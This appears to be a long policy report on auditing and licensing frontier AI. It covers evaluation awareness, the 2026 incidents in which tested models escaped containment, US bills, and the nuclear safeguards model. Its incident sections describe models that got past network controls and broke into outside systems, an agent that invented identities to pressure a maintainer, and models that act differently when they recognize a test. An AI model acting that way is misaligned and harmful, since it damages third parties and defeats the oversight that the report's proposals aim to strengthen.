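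The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several gaps between how models perform in tests and in use. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Another study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had tested well. Other researchers have bypassed safety training just by rewording harmful requests. The report notes that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, whereas computer scientists can't yet give that kind of assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior.

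Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. In the July test, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, but AISI doesn't claim that this rate would hold in other settings.

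### Models that recognize a test

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Even realistic tasks could then produce misleading results. The model might behave well because somebody is watching, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. It might also behave worse than usual because it takes the setting for a simulation without consequences.

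Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use. They showed the models one record at a time and asked, in several ways, which kind it was. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one record of each kind, the best model would pick out the evaluation about 89 percent of the time. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

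These scores show that models can recognize a test when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. To find out, researchers read the reasoning that some models write before they respond. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, saw an earlier Claude model reason about evaluations in up to a third of some runs. These counts are minimums, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

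The methods for measuring evaluation awareness also have problems. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

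Auditors have some ways to deal with models that can recognize a test. A commission could use the method of Li and colleagues to report, next to each result, how easily the model could tell that test from real use. With white-box access, it could also suppress the signals inside the model that correspond to awareness of a test and check whether the model still behaves well. Researchers have found such signals in some models, and changing them also changed safety-relevant behavior. Good behavior with the signals suppressed would be better evidence than a clean record alone, provided the commission had found the right signals.

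### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual protections turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked for answers elsewhere.

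OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A commission that tested only the bare model would have greatly overestimated the risk from ChatGPT users, while testing only ChatGPT would have missed the danger inside the company, where the harm occurred.

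The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported six runs in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed them until July. By then, a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 real systems.

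Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, a commission that made 1,000 of them would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one such incident. The runs weren't all alike, since four of the six came from a single exercise, but the calculation shows how easily an audit of ordinary size could miss a serious failure.

Anthropic's account also shows the opposite error in evaluation awareness, where a model mistakes a real environment for a test. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 correctly noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, but then wrongly concluded that the whole environment was a simulation. In another of the incidents, an internal research model decided that its target was real and stopped.

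AISI's agents targeted real people and organizations too. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. So within a few months, tests by two leading developers and the best-known government testing body had all reached outsiders.

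Audit commissions would want to test a very capable model on a hard task with its filters off, so they can't run their most dangerous tests from an ordinary office or a contractor's cloud account. A country could restrict such tests to a few approved sites and inspect each site before the first run. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. OpenAI requires monitoring of the written reasoning in every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It expects staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

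Software controls alone may not be enough, because OpenAI's models got past barriers that the company had tested. A commission might need to test the most capable models on machines with no physical connection to the outside world. This would make the tests safer but less realistic, and perhaps easier for a model to recognize. Country B would also have a stake in the choice, since its companies could be the next accidental targets. A treaty could set minimum standards for test sites and require states to report any test that escapes containment.

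### Auditing the company as well as the model

Auditors can answer some questions about how a company handles a model much more firmly than they can rule out a given behavior by the model. They can find out where the company keeps the weights and who can copy them. They can check whether monitoring was running on a certain day and what the staff did when it raised an alarm. A second auditor can check the first one's findings against the same records.

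An audit of this kind could have found several of the failures of 2026 without a theory of how the models think. OpenAI had monitors for many of its training runs and for most internal use of its coding agents, but not for the evaluations in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had also seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not learn how significant those signs were. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before testing would have helped to reveal its own mistake.

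Outsiders can also use records to reconstruct what happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to form their own understanding of how the agents had behaved. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

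Auditors may have no good way to answer some questions about a model without looking inside the company. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed the model's misbehavior. It worried more about a future model that seemed to behave better, because training might only have taught that model to avoid detection. METR says auditors can't tell whether this has happened from a traditional pre-release test, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. In this review, a confidentiality agreement would have let OpenAI block some of METR's conclusions.

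A license could therefore rest mainly on security, records and process. The authority would assume that any model trained above the compute threshold might be dangerous, whoever bore the burden of proving otherwise. It would let the company train the model, use it internally or offer it over the internet only under conditions such as strong protection of the weights and constant monitoring. The commissions would regularly check that the company met those conditions. Capability tests would still matter, because a demonstrated danger would be a reason to tighten the conditions or withdraw the license, but the authority would no longer have to base its decision solely on a clean result.

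This approach depends on complete records, and a hidden training run on idle chips would leave none. The authority also learns more about whether the company follows its procedures than about whether they work. For example, a log can prove that a filter examined every request, but not that it detected the dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well current risk management practices work in the real world.

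The approach does not work for open-weight releases, because the company cannot monitor or recall the downloaded copies. To license such a release, the authority would have to rely on a finding that the model would lack dangerous abilities even after other people modified it and gave it new tools.

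## Government licensing: what is permitted, by whom and on what proof

A license requirement makes an act illegal until the government permits it. A government could require a license for each of several steps in AI development, from buying chips to publishing weights, but refusing a license for one step can't undo the steps before it.

| Act | What a refusal can still prevent | What can go wrong anyway |
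|---|---|---|
| Buying chips in bulk | A new developer gathering enough computing power for a frontier model | Developers use chips they already own or rent |
| Running a large data center | Large training runs at that site | A developer splits a run among smaller sites |
| Training | The model's existence | A licensed run produces a more dangerous model than anyone expected |
| Using the model inside the company | Accidents during the company's own research | Someone steals the weights |
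| Offering the model to customers | Misuse by the public | Accidents inside the company, and theft |
| Publishing the weights | Copying that nobody can reverse | Another developer publishes a similar model |

The authority can prevent more by refusing a license early, but it has less evidence at that stage. When the company wants to publish the weights, the commissions can examine a finished model, but someone may already have stolen a copy.

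A law that covered only release would miss how developers test and use their models internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. Dean Ball notes in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026) that the leading developers also plan to devote much of their computing power to using their models internally to build better ones.

The United States already licenses chip sales to China, and the results show how much depends on who decides. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Of these, 225,000 were for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips through data centers abroad, a loophole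 the department addressed only in November.

### One company's application

Suppose country A requires separate licenses for training, internal use and release. A company first applies for a license to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. It submits its training plans, the location of its chips, its security measures and the test results of its previous model. The cyber commission finds that too many employees can copy the weights, so the licensing authority grants the license on condition that the company first restricts access.

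The authority also requires two pauses, one at 10^25 FLOP, just under three days into the run, and one halfway through. During each pause, the commissions spend two days testing the unfinished model, so they can spot a sudden jump in dangerous abilities before the run ends. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so the pauses add about $19 million to a $139 million run unless the company finds other work for the chips.

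When training ends, the company gets a license to use the model internally, provided it monitors every use and keeps the model off outside networks during tests. It then applies to release the model. The biology commission reports that the unfiltered model gives useful advice on a difficult step in making a pathogen, and that the filters block almost all such requests. The cyber commission reports that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks. The loss-of-control commission has seen no unsanctioned actions in 1,000 runs.

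The authority lets the company offer the model over the internet but not publish its weights. Only customers whose identity the company has checked may use the hacking tools. The company can appeal any condition to a tribunal cleared to read the commissions' secret test results.

Four months later, a researcher finds a simple way around the biology filter, and the authority suspends the release license. The law has to specify whether the suspension remains in force during an appeal. If an appeal lifts the suspension, the company can keep a dangerous product on sale for months by going to court, but if the suspension stays in force and was a mistake, the company could lose most of the model's commercial life. A reasonable compromise would be to let the order take effect at once but expire after a few weeks unless the authority justifies it at a hearing.

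### Who has to prove what

When test evidence is weak, a licensing decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows at most one unsanctioned action in 10,000 runs. The loss-of-control commission's 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a rate of zero and with a rate of 0.3 percent, which is 30 times the limit. The government would therefore lose if it had to prove that the model exceeds the limit, and the company would lose if it had to prove that the model meets it, because that would take about 30,000 clean runs.

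Conditions on security and monitoring avoid this problem. To suspend the company's license for unmonitored use, the authority would need only the logs from a day when the monitors were off.

A license condition deters violations only if the penalty is heavy enough. A fine of $1 million a day, which appears in several American proposals, is about a fifth of the daily cost of running the invented company's chips. A company that expected a large profit from finishing a month ahead of its rivals might choose to pay the fine. Country A would need much larger fines, or the power to shut the data center down.

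### Approval in advance, or power to intervene

Nuclear reactors and medicines need approval from regulators in advance. In the United States, a company needs permission to build a reactor and to operate it. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews applications and advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, much as an audit commission would advise a licensing authority.

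A drug maker also needs permission twice. It can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. To sell the drug, it must show that the drug is safe and provide substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that it works. The 30-day rule would be easy to copy for AI training, although the wait would be longer than the invented company's whole training run. The approval rule would be harder to copy. The FDA can ask for a trial that compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, but no AI test yet gives an authority comparable grounds for approving a model.

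The EU's AI Act doesn't require government permission before a general-purpose model goes on sale. Developers who use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that they will reach that threshold. They must also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

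This approach avoids long queues for approval and lets the regulator learn from real use. It suits a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can withdraw within hours. But it can't undo a theft or recall downloaded weights, so a treaty against the spread of dangerous models would need at least one control that takes effect before the weights leave the developer's servers.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before launching a public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. The measures don't cover organizations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they don't regulate training or internal use.

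China has also published pass marks for AI services. Under a 2024 technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee, the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025, providers should check at least 1,000 answers by hand and find at least 90 percent acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Much of the testing concerns political and other unlawful content. A 5 percent failure rate may be tolerable for such content, but it would be far too high for requests about making a pathogen. China has officials who are used to approving AI services in advance, but a treaty would have to set different tests for them to apply.

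### The 2023 case for licensing

Two dozen researchers at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote the best-known early argument for licensing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It argues that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly.

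Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards for frontier models, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. A government could let a supervisory authority punish violations, or it could require a license to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. They didn't choose between these options, and they warned against both overregulation and moving too slowly. Their proposed standards included risk assessments before deployment and an examination by outside experts. The results would determine whether a developer could release a model freely, with protections, or not at all.

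CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI also openly supported licensing in 2023. By the time that report came out, the US government was fighting even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. California and New York nevertheless passed laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. The laws mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they will manage severe risks. Lawmakers have mostly adopted the 2023 ideas about standards and visibility but left out licensing.

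### What a president can do without Congress

LawAI examined eleven groups of existing US government powers and concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation. Some of the existing powers could still be used for parts of such a system.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, allows the president to direct parts of American industry for national defense. President Biden used it to make developers report on their training runs, security and test results. In theory, a president could also use it to reserve scarce chips for companies that meet the government's conditions. LawAI calls this step unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, because no president has used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War. The version of the act that LawAI studied was due to expire in September 2025, so a president can use it now only if Congress has renewed it.

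Export controls can reach AI models as well as chips, because the rules treat software and data as goods. Under these rules, a company can "export" something by showing it to a foreigner inside the United States. That may explain how an export rule could take a model away from American customers too, since a company that can't tell which users are foreign has to cut off everyone.

The rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely obtain. A president could therefore use them against a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but probably couldn't use them to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. The existing powers are especially weak against publication, which is the hardest act in the table above to reverse.

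### The license that nobody had written

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the order as a request for early access. Later that month, the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. One of them was Claude Fable 5, which the government had placed under export controls. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies.

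Ball had predicted that the voluntary order would work as a compulsory license, and in Hyperdimensional he treated these events as proof. He complained mainly that nobody knew how to qualify. The administration, he wrote, did not seem to know which protections would make it comfortable with a broad release, so it would refuse every request. It also lacked people who could write a standard. Senior officials had fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, within days of hiring him, and the rest of the staff had reportedly been ordered not to work for much of the crisis.

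Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the matter. His prediction of constant refusal was too gloomy, since the government lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic changed the model's protections. But that outcome supports his description of the system as a license, because the government withheld permission until the company had made changes. An outsider still couldn't tell which changes had been necessary, or whether another company would have received the same answer.

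Country B could learn little from such a decision. A foreign inspector can check a license against the criteria for granting it, but if the criteria are secret or don't exist, the inspector can confirm only that the US government granted the license.

### What Congress is considering

Most of the federal proposals would let developers release a model unless the government intervenes. The proposals differ mainly in who could stop a release and how easily.

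| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | How it would do so | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Introduced July 23; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government judges the model unsafe | The government blocks release, and the company can go to court | No text published by mid-September |
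| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge | Pitched to lawmakers by mid-October |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Serious and immediate danger | Targeted emergency authority | Outline published November 19 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Possible catastrophic harm | Homeland Security orders emergency action | Introduced in July |
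| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | The developer hasn't complied with a federal testing program | The law itself bans deployment | Introduced in 2025 |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The government would license the reviewers rather than the models. It could revoke a reviewer's license if the reviewer's work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of private review. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make a company fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

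A developer who received an emergency order could ask for a fast hearing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, and the developer could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, about twice the daily cost of the invented company's chips, and deliberate violations would be crimes. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, so the act would replace improvised decisions like those of June with a single procedure, at least in such emergencies.

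Anthropic's draft would make intervention harder. CNA reports that the government could intervene only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of such a danger, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the department, which would then have to persuade a judge before it could intervene. The company could pay its own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on their findings. Gujarat's factories also paid their auditors directly, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed.

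Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval in advance protects a company from the kind of order that Anthropic received in June. It also leaves the model running during the legal dispute, unless the judge acts very quickly.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Because the government could block a release, this draft might come closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act does, depending on whether developers would have to wait for a decision before release.

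Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. It includes required safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and emergency powers, and would let states adopt stricter rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name, which would have NIST lead the testing and verification of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

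The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a company to act, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The oldest bill in the table comes closest to a license. According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, its main rule is that nobody may deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in an Energy Department testing program and handing over whatever the department requests, including the weights. The fine is at least $1 million a day. In the summary, however, the developer only has to participate, and the department doesn't have to find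 the model safe. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the department would have to send Congress a plan that recommends licensing requirements based on the test results.

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Since then, Democrats have won both chambers, and Trahan is reworking the act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of the use of AI systems to build better ones. Bills that haven't passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress. The new majority would then still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

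Even if one of the emergency bills passed, it would supply only part of what a treaty needs. A government that can halt a dangerous model has passed the hardest test of its control over developers, but an emergency power doesn't give foreign inspectors a list of approved training runs, sites and conditions to check. The United States could also require developers to register every large training run in advance. This would be much easier to pass than full licensing and would give inspectors a record to compare with what they find.

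### Objections to licensing

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing of AI are technically and institutionally feasible in the United States. It concludes that proposals often don't fit the harms they target, and that regulators can't satisfy every goal at once because aims such as safety, fairness and privacy conflict. This criticism applies less to the licensing chain than to a general AI license, since the chain covers only a few catastrophic dangers, but the institutional part of the criticism is harder to answer.

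**Regulators know less than developers.** The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, less than the invented company spends on chips for one training run. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) raises a related problem with a regulatory plan that OpenAI published the same year. It argues that the plan looks like a list of duties, but that some steps must come before others and OpenAI doesn't say so. Licensing also has to be built in order. An authority can't judge applications before it has standards, and it can't write good standards before somebody has developed reliable tests and hired people to run them.

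Ball would begin with the companies' own safety frameworks, have private experts check that the companies follow them, and improve the standards with experience. He suggests that one body could specialize in cyberattacks, another in biology and a third in how companies use AI to build better AI. The government could even bar the largest developers from the field unless these bodies certified them. That version would effectively be a license, and it is very close to a set of audit commissions. At first, however, a company could pass by keeping modest promises. An authority could reduce that problem by setting a few minimum requirements of its own, such as protection of the model weights, which it can define without knowing exactly how dangerous a model is.

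**Licensing may protect the biggest companies.** Three audits at $1 million each are a small cost for a company that trains a $139 million model but a serious one for a start-up. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold spares small companies, but it also lets a well-funded laboratory with no customers train a very dangerous model outside the rules. To protect competition, a government could instead pay for small developers' audits and still require licenses according to how dangerous a model is.

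Delays cost large companies money too. Ball points out that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of waiting leaves them less time to do so. Fixed deadlines for decisions would help, but they would also tempt an understaffed authority to approve applications it hadn't finished examining.

Legal definitions based on training compute can be avoided and become outdated. Several American rules apply only to training runs that use more than 10^26 operations. The invented company's run uses exactly that amount, so those rules wouldn't cover it, and another developer could plan to stop just below the threshold. Better training methods will also let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Ball expects that models may eventually change every hour or differ for every user, which strengthens his case for certifying companies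 instead of models. A treaty could adopt that approach if each company's license required an up-to-date inventory of its most capable models and everyone who can copy them. Without the inventory, foreign inspectors would know which companies were licensed but not which models might have spread beyond them.

**Secrecy makes arbitrary decisions easier.** An authority has good reasons to hide its test questions on bioweapons and what it knows about a model's weak points, but much less reason to hide the standard applicants must meet. Country A could publish its criteria, give each applicant written reasons and let judges with security clearance review the secret evidence. It could also publish every refusal and suspension, with the dangerous details removed.

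These steps would help against favoritism, but they wouldn't stop a company from training its models to pass. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that mandatory incident reporting rewards developers equally whether their models stop trying to escape or try only when nobody is watching. In both cases, the authority receives fewer reports. To tell the two apart, the authority would need the kind of access inside the company that METR asked for, and it would have to make that access a condition of the license before the reports stopped.

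## How nuclear safeguards rest on national licensing

Each government, rather than the IAEA, licenses the nuclear plants in its country. It also keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them on site. Governments adopted this arrangement only after a plan for direct international control had failed. An AI treaty built on national licenses would copy the arrangement.

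### The authority proposed in 1946

In March 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by advisers to the US State Department, proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The authority would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that enriched uranium or produced plutonium. It would license countries to do safer work, such as research with small reactors.

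The advisers did not trust inspection alone, because inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful national plant was secretly serving a weapons program. If only the authority could run such plants, finding one in national hands would be sufficient warning. National licensing removes that warning, because a licensed plant looks much the same whether or not someone is diverting its plutonium. Inspectors would face the same problem with a licensed data center that trains an undeclared model.

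The advisers' distinction between safe and dangerous work also proved unreliable. They hoped to "denature" plutonium by mixing its isotopes so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. In its current safeguards glossary, the IAEA treats all plutonium as usable in weapons unless at least 80 percent of it is the rare isotope plutonium-238.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He kept the authority and added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. It was also developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory to foreign managers while the United States still had the only nuclear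 weapons.

In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet consent, it went no further. Historians still disagree about whether either the United States or the Soviet Union seriously wanted an agreement.

The IAEA began work in 1957 with a much narrower role. It was to promote peaceful nuclear energy and apply safeguards to projects that it assisted or that states asked it to cover. The NPT later made safeguards compulsory for most countries.

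### The treaty's obligations

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) treats a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five members qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the treaty's full text.

| Article | Whom it binds | Obligation or right |
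|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Never give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and never help other states to acquire them |
| II | All other members | Never receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III, paragraph 1 | All other members | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| III, paragraph 2 | Everyone | Export nuclear material and specialized equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if safeguards will cover the material |
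| IV | Everyone | Respect each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and share equipment, materials and information |
| VI | Everyone | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |
| X | Everyone | A member may leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let inspectors check. In return, they get access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. Inspectors verify only the non-nuclear countries' side of this bargain. Article VI, which contains the disarmament promise, sets no deadline, and nobody inspects the nuclear powers to see whether they are negotiating in good faith.

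The NPT doesn't require its five nuclear powers to accept safeguards, but they have volunteered some civilian facilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's findings for them covered only the selected facilities where it had applied safeguards. An AI treaty that copied this exemption would excuse the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, from inspection. A treaty could borrow the NPT's inspection methods, but it would have to apply them to the leading powers too.

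The treaty's negotiators also had to agree on what counted as spreading the weapons. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union objected to American plans for sharing nuclear weapons within NATO, because it thought they would give West Germany control over such weapons. Article I therefore bans transferring either the weapons or control over them, directly or indirectly. An AI treaty would need a similar definition. If a company runs a dangerous model on its own servers and lets an allied country's army use it, the ally gets most of the benefit even though the weights never leave the company.

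Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw without a vote by the other members on whether its reasons are good enough. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing under this article.

### What the treaty leaves to national regulators

The NPT contains no inspection procedures. Each state without nuclear weapons negotiates a separate agreement with the IAEA, based on a model text in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Specialists call the model INFCIRC/153, after its document number.

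Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up and maintain a system to account for and control its nuclear material. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings, partly through its own measurements. Paragraph 31 requires the agency to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. The IAEA describes the basic idea, in an article on these systems, as having a national organization in each state lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible.

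INFCIRC/153 covers measurements, records and reports in detail but leaves licensing rules to the state. The IAEA's glossary lists licensing, national inspections and independent audits among the controls a national system can include. The treaty creates the duty to accept safeguards, the national regulator decides who may handle nuclear material and requires them to keep accounts of it, and the IAEA checks whether those accounts are accurate.

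When a company wants to open a plant that handles plutonium, the national regulator decides whether to license it. Before any nuclear material arrives, the state sends the IAEA a description of the plant, including its layout, its capacity and how the operator will measure material. The IAEA and the state then divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains. They also choose the strategic points where inspectors will take measurements or install equipment.

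Once the plant is running, the operator records every movement of nuclear material and keeps the records for at least five years. The state reports each month's inventory changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time, the operator stops to measure all the nuclear material in the plant, and the state reports the result within 30 days. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records, and the records with the material. They also take samples, test the operator's instruments and attach seals.

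INFCIRC/153 limits what inspectors may do. On routine inspections, they have access only to the agreed strategic points and the records. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice for plutonium plants and a week for most others, although they can make some routine visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials along. The document also caps inspection time. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year can receive at most 30 × √8,000, or about 2,683, inspector-days a year, enough for seven inspectors every day. The cap for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year.

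Within these limits, the IAEA can inspect less where the national system works well. It considers whether the state reports on time, whether the reports match the inspectors' own findings, and how independent the plant's operators are of the national accounting system. An AI treaty could create the same incentive by giving a country fewer foreign inspections if its audit commissions were independent of the companies and their past findings had proved accurate. The risk is that a government with a convincing but dishonest system would also get fewer inspections.

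The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if a state's information isn't adequate. It first has to consult the state, which must agree to the extra access. If the matter is urgent, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can call on the state to act at once, even during a dispute. Routine inspections are a poor way to find a secret plant because they take place at sites the state has already declared. Iraq exploited this weakness before 1991.

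### Secrets, military exemptions and the burden of proof

INFCIRC/153 also addresses problems that an AI treaty would face. Inspectors may examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises without taking copies away. If one step in a plant contains a trade secret, the state can ask for a separate material balance area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out without seeing the process. METR did something similar to the first method when it read a developer's unredacted safety document. The second could help protect training methods if inspectors could measure enough from outside.

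The military exemption would be harder to copy safely. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine. It must tell the IAEA how much material it is withdrawing and arrange for safeguards to resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to classified information about the military activity. A similar exemption for military AI could remove a country's most dangerous models from inspection. A government could also move a civilian training run to a military site just to keep inspectors out.

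The rule on proof is more useful. The Board can report a state to the UN Security Council after finding that the agency *cannot verify* that no material was diverted, and it doesn't have to establish that any was. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, country A couldn't avoid a finding by refusing to show its records. Inspectors would only need to explain which records they had asked for and why they couldn't confirm the declaration without them.

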